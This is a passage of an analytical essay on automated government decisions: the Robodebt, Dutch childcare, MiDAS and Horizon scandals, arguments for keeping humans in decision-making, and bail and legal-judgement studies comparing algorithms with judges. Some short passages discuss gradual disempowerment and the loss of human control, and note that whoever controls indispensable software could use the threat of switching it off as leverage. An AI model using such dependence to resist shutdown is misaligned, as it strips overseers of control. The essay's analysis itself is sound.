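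Terry Carney, who worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years according to the Goulburn Post, decided one of these cases in March 2017, six months after the launch. He required the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and in its written answer it skipped two questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging was not lawful.

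The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling. It did not appeal this or any other adverse first-level ruling, and it did not tell the tribunal about Carney's decision in later cases. It corrected the debts of people who won but kept averaging everyone else's income, reasoning that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, but an appeal would usually have produced a public one. Kyrou recounts that an internal recommendation in May 2018 opposed a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

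The department's secretary never heard about the rulings, either. The official who ran internal reviews told the royal commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

So the tribunal members had the necessary skill. They noticed that a yearly total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, saw why this mattered to someone with no work, and gave reasons that the recipient could use. But they could rule only on individual debts and had no power over the scheme. In De Haan's terms, the institution had people who grasped the reasons but no procedure for making it act on them. More practice for tribunal members would not have fixed this, but a duty to publish their decisions might have, and the tribunal's successor now has that duty. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended giving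 frontline staff better ways to raise problems and having senior managers spend some time serving the public themselves.

None of this refutes the worry about deskilling, because Robodebt lasted only about four years, and its critics had learned to judge debts long before it began.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the people with authority heard objections to a policy on childcare allowance fraud but upheld it for years. From 2012 the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they made mistakes in their childcare allowance paperwork or paid too little of their own share of the cost, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). Officials regarded dual nationality as a reason for suspicion. According to Dutch News (2023), families had to repay sums that sometimes reached tens of thousands of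 euros, and they could not appeal or apply for debt relief.

Software helped choose which applications to check, but officials stopped the payments. Families mainly lost access to a person who would help with a form or treat an error as a mistake rather than as fraud. A second parliamentary inquiry, covered in NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), found that digitisation and budget cuts had reduced help for people who struggled with forms, while stricter fraud laws led agencies to punish innocent mistakes more severely.

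According to Dutch News (2021), the authority labelled at least 10,000 people fraudsters, and some lost jobs, marriages and homes. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of one group of parents and recommended compensation, but had no power to order it. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that a small fault could cost a family its whole allowance. The first parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. According to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020), the inquiry concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part.

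This gives reason to doubt that human-run courts will correct an automated agency. The judges had the files, the time and the power to overrule it, but families still waited about seven years.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) made fraud findings against people who had claimed unemployment benefits. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. A state review of some of these cases found that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

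The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports a later, less damning review, in which the agency reversed 47.5 percent of 14,454 cases. Neither review covered everyone, so the overall error rate could be very different from both figures. In 72 percent of the reversed cases, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and inferred that the person had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The same mistake occurred in Australia's Robodebt scheme three years later.

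Claimants were the first to notice the false accusations, since they knew which weeks they had worked. Those who appealed usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit in which only 8 percent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Open Minds treats the other 92 percent as the system's error rate. This overstates the error rate if people with good cases were more likely to appeal. Many people could not appeal in time because the agency had not properly notified them of the accusation, and a successful appeal cleared only the person who brought it.

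The agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, and had trained staff make them instead. MiDAS was the shortest of the four failures, but the agency was still refunding more than $20.8 million two years later, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

### Horizon

Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, recorded how much money each branch should have had but made no decisions about people. When its faults caused it to show a shortfall that did not exist, Post Office investigators accused the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and in many cases the Post Office itself prosecuted them.

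About 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon inquiry's report (summarised in Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that some 236 went to prison and that only 50 to 60 of the people prosecuted escaped conviction. The inquiry found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through.

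Every formal human step remained in place. An investigator interviewed the subpostmaster, a lawyer decided to prosecute, and a court convicted. But the check on whether any money was missing had weakened. English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not, and a subpostmaster with only a till and a printout had little hope of finding any. This resembles automation bias more than deskilling, because a judge who knew how to weigh evidence could still accept the printout.

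Subpostmasters objected from early on, and Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them in 2009. The Post Office later dismissed Second Sight, an independent investigation firm, and spent more than £100 million resisting the subpostmasters in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Post Office stopped bringing private prosecutions in 2015. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls, ten years after the first press report and twenty years after the first wrongful conviction.

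The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some senior employees knew, or should have known, that the system made errors, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate. He has not yet given his full account of why, and wrote in July that the remaining five volumes were still some months from completion (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

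### Whether people would have done the same without software

A rival explanation is that governments wanted to save money and thought badly of people on benefits, and that the computers were incidental. If so, officials under the same orders would have done the same harm by hand.

Staff were involved in Robodebt both before and after its full launch, but their presence did not stop the unlawful averaging of yearly tax data. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff relied on that data to raise a debt if a recipient didn't respond. When the online system later failed to cope, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries, and the averaging continued.

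People, not a computer, hid the problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* records findings that one official intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the cabinet proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. In The Westminster Tradition's interview *Kylie Kilgour, Deputy Commissioner at the NACC*, Kilgour discussed four contributing factors: ignorance of the law, failure to work with lawyers, rushed timelines and senior pressure. All four could also occur in an office that used only paper.

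Scott Morrison, the minister who approved development of the scheme, goes further and calls income averaging a longstanding practice in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the royal commission agreed that officers had sometimes averaged income before the scheme. They had done it in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the result matched their actual earnings, which the warehouse worker in the example would have refused to do.

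The number of cases is harder to explain without software. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which officers would have needed 43 years to review at 20,000 a year. The government could have hired more officers, but the predicted savings depended on having almost none. A hostile policy run by hand would still have hurt people, but probably far fewer, and the officer who rang the warehouse would have learned that the job ended in December. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission, which called removing the human element "a key factor in the harm". That seems right, as long as "a key factor" isn't taken to mean the only cause.

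Of the three cases, the Dutch one is best explained by bad law rather than automation. Officials and judges applied a harsh rule to families for years, and the rule would have been just as harsh if clerks had picked the files. Bad law explains less in Australia, where the statute was sound and the government ignored it. In Michigan, the inference would also have been wrong if a person had made it, but the agency based fraud findings on it without requiring anyone to approve them.

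Horizon is the hardest case to blame on policy rather than software, because no welfare policy was involved and there would have been no false shortfalls to prosecute without the software's errors. But those errors led to prison sentences only because managers defended the data and courts believed them.

Keeping people in the process would therefore not have prevented these scandals on its own. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms that followed Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper structural reasons for such harm. Still, in both Australia and Britain, a court that the responsible institution did not control ended the scandal. If the tribunal and the courts had used the department's own software, the warehouse worker would have had no independent body to appeal to.

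### Warning signs

These signs come from systems known to have failed. Some well-run systems probably show one or two of them, and nobody has counted how often, so the signs are a reason to check the files but not proof of harm. Outsiders can look for them only if they know a system exists. In a review of 23 Australian agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

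- Adverse decisions increase much faster than the staff who could examine them. Dividing staff hours by decisions gives the longest time that anyone could have spent on each, a sum also worth doing for insurers' rapid sign-offs and Medicare's AI-assisted review of treatment requests.
- Staff can't explain a decision to the person it affects. Robodebt notices did not show how the department had calculated the debt, and Dutch parents lost their allowance without being told why.
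- The person affected has to prove the system wrong. Robodebt recipients needed payslips up to five years old, although the department's own website had told people to keep them for six months.
- Complaints lead back to the system that caused them. Robodebt's designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and the department told its officers to send people back to the website.
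- The institution treats a mistake or a mismatch as dishonesty. Robodebt added a 10 percent penalty without evidence that the recipient had failed to report anything, and in the Dutch system an "administrative error without malicious intent" could start a fraud investigation, as the Associated Press reported.
- People who appeal often win, and the rule stays the same. A low number of appeals is no reassurance if, as in Michigan, people don't learn of the decision in time.
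- The institution avoids getting an independent answer. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice said that Robodebt's averaging was not permissible, and the government never asked for the final version.

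## Deciding whether moral competence is worth preserving

An agency that finds these signs could respond by buying better software. To justify having people decide cases as well, it needs a reason that would still apply if the software improved. Philosophers and AI researchers offer five main arguments, which start from practice, reasons, revision, respect and influence. The arguments differ in how many decisions they would have people make, and only some would still hold if the software never made a mistake. Human error and prejudice are reasons against having people decide.

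### Practice

People become good at judging moral cases only by deciding real ones, and automation leaves them fewer to decide. A society that automates enough of its decisions will therefore have too few people who can judge such cases well.

According to the plan from the Australian National University, software also takes over the simple cases first, and these are the cases on which people build their expertise. A new caseworker might spend her first year on applicants who have lost a job and have nothing in the bank, which gives her something to compare the funeral file with when it arrives. If software handles the easy files and refers only the unusual ones, the funeral file may be her first case.

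Vallor's argument is weakest in its claim that soldiers can acquire military virtues only through military practice. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, quotes Vallor's statement that these virtues "cannot be acquired in the classroom, or even in a simulator" and objects that this would make a soldier's courage a different thing from anyone else's. Civilians would then have no basis for judging their own army, and most soldiers would never become virtuous, because the average soldier sees too little combat to form habits from it. Hovd thinks soldiers bring their character with them and learn to apply it to war.

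Vallor holds up Hugh Thompson as a model of military virtue. Thompson was an American helicopter pilot who came upon US soldiers massacring Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968 and landed between the troops and the people running from them. Hovd doubts that Thompson owed his moral sense mainly to war, citing his earlier life. Thompson's family valued discipline and denounced the racism around them in Georgia, and he had been a boy scout and active in his church.

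None of this favours classroom teaching over practice, since a childhood like Thompson's is full of practice. But it does suggest that practice in one part of life carries over to another. That weakens the case for keeping a welfare office open for its educational value, because caseworkers may already learn what they need at home.

But officials also need some local knowledge. To handle the funeral file well, an official has to know that families pool money for burials, and that the contributions can look like wages on a bank statement. A simulation could teach her this. Trainees could decide a hundred invented files in a month, with a senior colleague criticising each decision. But the people who write the files and criticise the decisions must have dealt with applicants recently enough to know how they live. Training can therefore reduce the number of real decisions that people must make,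 but probably not to zero. Nobody appears to have compared simulated and real decisions as ways of learning moral judgement, so how far the number could fall is a guess.

### Reasons

If people defer to a system that gives verdicts without reasons, they learn to predict the verdicts, stop working out what would justify them, and eventually lose the ability to produce reasons.

Today, a lawyer whose client faces eviction can read the high court's earlier opinions, find the ground on which a similar tenant lost, and argue that her client's case is different or that the court was wrong. If an AI that gave no explanations replaced the court, as in the Australian team's example, she could only look up how often such tenants lose. Her forecast might be excellent, but she couldn't argue against the earlier ruling, because the court gave no reasons for it. After a generation of such rulings, there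 would be little law left to study apart from the statistics.

This example is out of date in one respect, because a current language model can write a full opinion, with precedents and an answer to the losing side. But the opinion may not explain the verdict. A model might refuse the funeral applicant because the file resembles those that officials refused in the past, and then cite the deposits as its reason. Human judges also sometimes decide first and find their reasons afterwards.

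Even a doubtful reason is useful if people can test it. Suppose the refusal letter cites the deposits. The agency can rerun the file without them, and if the result is still a refusal, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. A changed result proves less, since the deposits might have mattered for a reason the letter omits. Still, an agency could run this test on thousands of files, which no one can do with a judge.

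The argument therefore mostly supports demanding better software, and the Australian plan itself calls it vital to develop systems that present reasons. The argument gives human-run processes a smaller role. Opinions preserve moral reasoning only if people read them critically, and in the laptop experiments by Landes and colleagues, plausible reasons swayed people no more than a recommendation alone. Lawyers who had to argue against the opinions would probably read them more carefully than officials who only had to file them.

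### Revision

Moral standards change, but an automated system keeps applying the ones it got from its designers or training data. If the people around it can no longer judge cases, they will not notice when its standards are out of date. The Australian team calls the remedy "moral upgrades" and thinks a society must keep enough moral skill to carry them out continually.

The Dutch childcare cases illustrate the problem. A model trained on the highest administrative court's rulings up to 2018 would have learned to take away a family's whole allowance over a small fault, and it would have been accurate by the legal standard of the time.

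The team assumed that AI systems are conservative because they learn from past data. Reliance on past data is less of an obstacle to change now, because an agency can give a language model a new rule in a sentence, but someone still has to recognize that the old rule is unjust. A system could update itself from opinion polls, but a majority can be wrong, and if people take their moral views from such systems, the polls will increasingly measure the systems' own influence.

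People often discover that a rule is unjust when they have to apply it to somebody. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that even if an AI reached exactly the verdicts human judges would reach under current law, judges who confront particular cases keep open the question of whether the law is right. They have to look at both the punishment and the person, and may start to wonder whether the punishment fits the person.

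One objection is that a few specialists could do this work. A country needs only one law commission, and thirty well-chosen people could study a sample of the system's decisions every year and recommend changes.

Specialists could do much of the work of revision, but they would need to know where to look. In Robodebt, the people who saw that something was wrong included government lawyers, charity workers, tribunal members and recipients who knew which months they had worked. A commission could have understood the law on income averaging without ever hearing that the letters were going to old addresses. The specialists would also need successors, who would have to learn from cases somewhere. Still, the numbers needed are modest, and many of the people who exposed Robodebt had never decided a claim. They needed a clear notice and someone independent to complain to. The argument from revision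 therefore supports keeping some human-run processes, spread across different roles. It also supports publicity and appeals, which would be worth having even if software made every first decision.

### Respect

Suppose a court sentences a woman to life in prison, or her insurer refuses to pay for the treatment that would save her. According to Susienka, she deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake for her. Software cannot appreciate this, however accurate it is. So letting software decide wrongs her, even if every human expert would have made the same decision.

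Susienka relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply because they are moral agents. In a grave decision, this respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight", which means making the judgement her own and facing what it will do to the other person. An official who reads out a system's answer has not done this. Finding someone to blame for errors would not help, because Susienka's complaint applies even when there are no errors. The duty is strongest between people who already have a relationship, such as doctor and patient or judge and defendant.

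Susienka argues that an AI system can't bear the weight of such decisions because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability, whereas a judge could go to prison and a doctor will one day be a patient. Her other complaint, that software judges people by statistics about others like them, is less convincing. She writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, but doctors base prognoses on earlier patients and nobody thinks those prognoses worthless. A model given a person's whole file can also draw on much more than a postcode.

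The woman in prison might reply that she would rather have had the right sentence. For many people, a fair and accurate outcome matters more than the decider's state of mind, especially if they belong to a group that human deciders have a record of treating badly. Susienka largely grants this. She accepts that someone from such a group may prefer an AI judge, and she would not necessarily prevent it. She also cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, but she takes this support as a sign of mistrust that societies ought to investigate before acting on it.

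Susienka replies that something is lost even where automation is the best option available, and that a society that keeps choosing it gives up on improving its own judges. This rebuts the claim that nothing is lost, but it doesn't show that the loss outweighs the benefit of a more accurate verdict. Since she allows people to waive a human decision, her argument is best read as requiring an agency to offer one. The agency would then need enough deciders for everyone with a grave case who asked, and the deciders would need enough time to take each case seriously, because a clerk with four minutes per file takes on very little of the moral burden of deciding.

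### Influence

According to the argument from influence, governments serve their people partly because people vote, and partly because governments need them to pay taxes, fight and run the offices. AI could do much of this work. A government that no longer needed its people would have less reason to serve them, and voters would have less power to make it do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the same argument about the economy and culture, and warns that the combined effect could be a permanent loss of human control over society, and possibly human extinction.

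Kulveit and colleagues draw their main historical comparison with states that live on oil revenue. These states depend less on taxing their citizens, and the paper describes them as freer to ignore what citizens want. Governments also depend on clerks, who apply rules with discretion, and on police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. An AI system that the government fully controls does not object on grounds of conscience, which is one reason a government might prefer it.

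One objection is that governments staffed by people have mistreated their citizens throughout history. The Dutch officials who ruined families, and the judges who let them, were human. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and claim only that states' dependence on people has set an outer limit on mistreatment, because a state that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses. This reply is reasonable, but it limits the argument to extreme cases, and a government could automate its benefits office without coming close to one.

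Keeping a few human-run offices for the sake of skill would do little to preserve human influence over government. Staff have influence when the government can't do without them. If software could take over their work immediately, the government could ignore a strike or a refusal to cooperate. To preserve influence, a society would have to keep people in posts that the state depended on, perhaps in the police, the army and the courts, and accept the loss of efficiency. Kulveit and colleagues regard legal limits on AI's role as mostly stopgaps, because the more value such limits sacrifice, the harder companies and governments will try to get round them. Countries that kept the limits might also fall behind those that didn't.

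A reserve of trained people would protect the ability of governments and courts to shut down automated systems. If an agency still has staff who can run the benefits system by hand, a government or a court can order it to switch the software off. Without those staff, the order would stop people's payments, and whoever controls the software could use that as leverage.

### Deskilling the institution

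Hovd proposes a different account of how technology deskills people, in which what a person can do depends partly on their surroundings. When the NBA widened the lane in front of the basket from 6 feet to 12 in 1951, tall players who dominated from close range became less effective without losing any strength or technique. Similarly, new technology can change what an institution is able to do and leave capable people without the concepts or information to judge it.

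Hovd's example is the American use of drones. Drones are cheaper than crewed aircraft, their pilots need less training, and they carry no crew who could be killed, so the United States could carry out many more strikes. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, defended the strikes by arguing that nothing about the technology itself broke the laws of war, and that American airstrikes had targeted enemy leaders since the Second World War. Hovd finds this too narrow, because lawyers who compare one strike with another never consider how living for years under aircraft that may kill at any moment affects a population. An operator might judge each strike carefully and still be in no position to consider that effect.

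Robodebt followed the same pattern, because software turned a method that officers had used only occasionally into a mass operation. An officer who was good at handling single files would not have seen the whole operation. Those who did were senior managers, many of whom had little contact with individual files.

Hovd's account creates a difficulty for the proposal to keep human-run offices. Deciding individual claims makes caseworkers better at that task, but Hovd expects the more serious deskilling among leaders, who are responsible for what the institution does as a whole. Hovd also sees little problem with moral knowledge moving from professionals into the design of technology and procedures, as long as the institution doesn't lose it. On this view, an agency that had written a good rule about funeral money into its software would be no worse off when the official who thought of it retired.

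That seems right until the rule needs changing. But Hovd's criticism affects how an agency should set up its human-run offices. These offices should report what they find to the people who control the software, who also need figures on how many refusals it issues and to whom. Managers should also decide some claims themselves. Having senior managers spend time serving the public, as the royal commission recommended, would have made more difference to Robodebt than giving the compliance officers another year's practice.

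### Whether AI damages institutions by design

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, go much further than any of the writers above. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", in which they include the rule of law, universities and the press. They argue that the damage comes from using AI as its makers intended, not from bad governments misusing a neutral tool.

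Hartzog and Silbey describe three ways this happens. People hand skilled work to the machine and lose the expertise. The machine makes moral choices where nobody can see or dispute them, as when software selects which medical bills an insurer will pay and the patient learns only that the cost has gone up. And people deal with each other less, so they stop learning how to disagree and still work together. They cite a survey of workers who had received careless AI-written material from a colleague, in which 42 percent came to see that colleague as less trustworthy.

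The argument from practice leaves out their point about how expertise is passed on. When one employee takes over from another, she learns how the job is done and adapts it to new circumstances. If an office replaces the first employee with software, there is no handover, and what that person knew is lost to everyone who comes later. If so, a human-run process has to employ people of different ages who work together. Keeping a list of retired officials who could return in an emergency would preserve some skill for a while but would not pass it on.

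Hartzog and Silbey's point about moral choices includes the loss of people who are willing to refuse. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who did not report an apparent American missile launch to his superiors because he suspected, correctly, that the warning system was wrong. They argue that an AI system cannot show this kind of courage because it has nothing to lose. They also write that AI rarely produces truly original ideas. This is no longer true of the best systems, but their case doesn't depend on it, because an institution could receive brilliant suggestions from a machine and still have nobody willing to risk a career over them.

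In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, such as universities devoted to free inquiry and courts that hold the powerful to account. Real institutions often fall well short, and AI might repair some of their faults. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between flawed help from an AI system and no help, so the system shouldn't be compared with a competent lawyer.

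Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, sees the dispute as one about how to handle risk. In his response to Hartzog and Silbey, Perlman weighs the harms and benefits of each use of AI, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as arguing that the possible loss is so severe and irreversible that precaution should come first. Horwitz adds that people's commitment to institutional roles was weakening long before AI, and that AI may be making this decline worse.

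Perlman has the stronger argument on the general claim. Hartzog and Silbey hold that when AI is right, people become less skilled, and when it is wrong, people have to repair the damage, so the institution loses either way. This leaves out whatever good the right answers do. A claimant who gets the correct payment in a day instead of three months benefits, and so does the agency's reputation. Hartzog and Silbey would need to show that the loss of skill outweighs these gains, and a claim about the nature of all AI systems can't show that for a particular office.

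But Perlman's question applies equally to human-run processes. Keeping people in charge of a decision preserves whatever competence they have, which may be poor. An agency that wants to keep such a process to preserve skill should first check that the people running it have that skill.

### Moral upskilling

Automation might also improve moral skill. The Australian National University plan covers this possibility as fully as ways of preventing the loss. If robots bought the groceries and cooked the meals, parents would have more time for their children, and looking after a child is more morally demanding than shopping. AI might also help philosophers by checking whether their judgements about many cases are consistent and by separating reliable intuitions from self-serving ones. New powers can also create new duties. Anyone with a bank account now has to think about what she owes the world's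 poorest people, because she no longer has to move to where they live to help them.

These are possibilities, and the one about parents depends on what people do with the time. A benefits agency is easier to assess. If software checks identities and fills in forms, caseworkers could spend the hours they save talking to applicants, which would improve their judgement by teaching them more of the facts that no form covers. The agency could instead use the same software to cut staff, which wouldn't improve anyone's judgement.

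In their work on attention, Schuster and Lazar think recommendation systems could in principle help people focus on what matters. But as platforms now design them, these systems direct people toward whatever they are likely to engage with, which tends to weaken their skill at focusing on what matters. A benefits agency faces a similar choice when it designs tools for its officials. Software that pointed out four small deposits from four people with the same surname in one week would lead an official toward the funeral, while a fraud score computed from the same deposits would make her suspicious.

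Even the helpful version could leave her dependent on it. Schuster and Lazar's bicycle mechanic learned what to look for through practice, but an official may never learn to look for the deposits if the tool always points them out. The agency could test this by sometimes turning the prompts off. If she then notices more than she did before she had the tool, she has learned something from it.

Most of this upskilling requires that people still make decisions. Software can't help an official become a better judge of claims if it decides the claims itself. The hope of upskilling is therefore a reason to give officials better tools, and it gives little support to replacing officials. The philosophers are an exception, since they could use AI to test their intuitions even in a country with no caseworkers.

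### What the arguments support

The argument from practice explains how a society would lose moral skill, but not why the loss would matter. The Australian team offers two practical reasons: people must take over when a system fails, and they must correct it when its values go out of date. The first reason depends entirely on AI systems being fallible. That is a safe assumption today, but the reason would weaken as failures became rarer, unless the remaining ones were disastrous. If the systems never failed, the reason left would be that having people who can judge well is good in itself, a view the team traces to Aristotle. Many people would agree with that view but not want to pay for a human-run welfare office because of it.

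The need to correct a system's values is more durable. It would disappear only if a system could reliably recognise by itself that a widely accepted rule was unjust. Even then, people would have to decide whether to believe the system, and they would need moral competence of their own to decide well. Practice and revision together are the best argument for the original proposal, in which people keep deciding a limited share of cases. Training and simulation could reduce that share, but what people learn still has to reach those who control the software.

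The argument from reasons mainly supports software that gives reasons people can test. It would lose most of its force if systems reliably explained their verdicts, even if some verdicts were wrong.

The arguments from respect and influence hold even if AI makes no mistakes. Loss of influence becomes a greater worry as the systems improve, because a government can more easily do without people. But neither argument supports a small set of offices that exist to keep people in practice. Respect requires a human decision in every grave case where the person affected wants one, but does not require one in routine cases. Preserving influence requires people in posts that the state cannot run without, even if the work involves little moral judgement. A government that accepted either argument would have to employ far more people than it would need to preserve moral competence.

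## Counting what human decisions cost the people judged

Even a small human-run office puts claimants at risk if the software decides claims more accurately than the staff do, and the agency's budget doesn't show that risk. Every claim the agency gives the staff to keep them in practice is more likely to go wrong, and the claimant suffers the mistake. A woman whose rent depends on the decision bears this extra risk, without having volunteered and probably without knowing, so that officials can maintain skills that may help somebody else in ten years.

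Patients of trainee surgeons are in a similar position. But hospitals can only get surgeons by letting trainees operate, whereas an agency with good software could use it to decide the claim. How serious the objection is depends on whether the software decides better than people do, and by how much.

### Bail

American bail decisions offer the most developed evidence. A judge decides whether someone under arrest can go home before trial or must first deposit cash, and people who can't pay may stay in jail. The law often requires judges to consider only whether the person will miss a court date or commit another crime. Researchers can therefore check judges' predictions against what happened, but only for people who went home, because nobody knows what a jailed person would have done outside.

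In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by using differences between judges. The courts assigned cases at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so for many people whom a strict judge jailed, there were similar people whom a lenient judge had released and whose records the researchers could use (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, *Man and Machine*, 2026). In simulations, the researchers' model reduced crime, which here mostly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. The judges had released people with a 75 percent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48 percent risk.

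Those figures are the upper end of what a simulation produced. When Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, he estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing their decisions where they made such mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing all their decisions did so depended on how one weighs jail against crime.

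Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw a risk score and could overrule it. The cases came from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 percent of defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again had she released the 70 percent with the lowest scores. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent overruled it no better than chance.

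The other 10 percent beat the algorithm. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, which the score left out, while the weaker judges gave more weight to race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail.

The judges who predicted well had about as many years of experience as those who predicted badly, which counts against the idea that people will keep their skill if they keep practising. One possible reason is that a judge who jails a harmless person never learns of the mistake. But the study tested prediction, not moral judgement. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which set aside the main moral question in bail of how much risk justifies jailing someone whom no court has convicted.

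Two randomised trials show how much that question matters. Both tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history that comes with a recommendation on bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received the score in a random half. In these interim data, the score did not make the judges' decisions measurably more accurate. Following the recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions than the judges made, because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Llama 3, a language model given the facts the score is based on, made the same kind of mistake.

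These results are compatible with those of Angelova and colleagues, who adjusted the algorithm to each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations unchanged, and a score can rank people well but have too strict a threshold. For missed court dates, the judges clearly did better than the score if needless bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. Below that ratio, it was unclear which did better, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio tested.

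Judges in Utah were harsher than the risk score's recommendations. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases that judges decided from files, without a hearing. Judges who did not see the score demanded cash bail in 52.7 percent of cases even though it would have recommended release, compared with 46.1 percent for judges who saw it. Decisions made with the score therefore look better the more someone objects to cash bail. Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts what a person will do if released but does not show whether bail would change that, since some people will commit another crime either way.

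These studies count arrests and missed court dates because courts and police record them. More police in a neighbourhood can mean more arrests for the same conduct, so a model can look accurate partly by predicting where the police go. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust results about missed court dates more. Neither measure covers what a week in jail does to a harmless person's job or children.

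### Noise

Part of an algorithm's advantage is that it treats identical files identically. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. Bias is an average error in one direction. If ten officials read the funeral file and all wrongly refuse the grant, they may share a bias. If six refuse and four pay, the result depends on which official read the file.

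Some officials are stricter than others with everyone. Officials also differ in how they react to particular kinds of case, and the same official may decide differently when she is tired. For judgements on a numerical scale, such as the length of a prison sentence, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, so reducing noise improves accuracy even if the bias stays the same.

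Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges even when courts assigned cases at random. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the bail judges, and it did better than the judges at reducing crime, presumably because it had learned their general approach without their inconsistencies.

But software can also be consistently wrong, as Robodebt was when it averaged everyone's income in the same way. When officials err differently, a claimant who loses can point to someone like her who won, but a fault in the software affects everyone in her position. Researchers also learn from disagreement. Kleinberg and colleagues could estimate what jailed people would have done if released only because judges disagreed about whom to jail. If every court followed the same software, researchers couldn't compare the people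 it always jailed with similar people who were released, unless the courts released some of them as an experiment.

### Applying the law

Bail decisions depend heavily on a forecast, while a benefits official's work is closer to applying a rule to somebody's circumstances. Language models have done well on some tests of applying rules. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether the lower court had followed precedent and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, as law students had, whereas the judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like a judge, but failed.

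In April 2026 Posner described a further experiment, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes. Posner was not sure this was a strength. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked, noting that they also apply rules rigidly.

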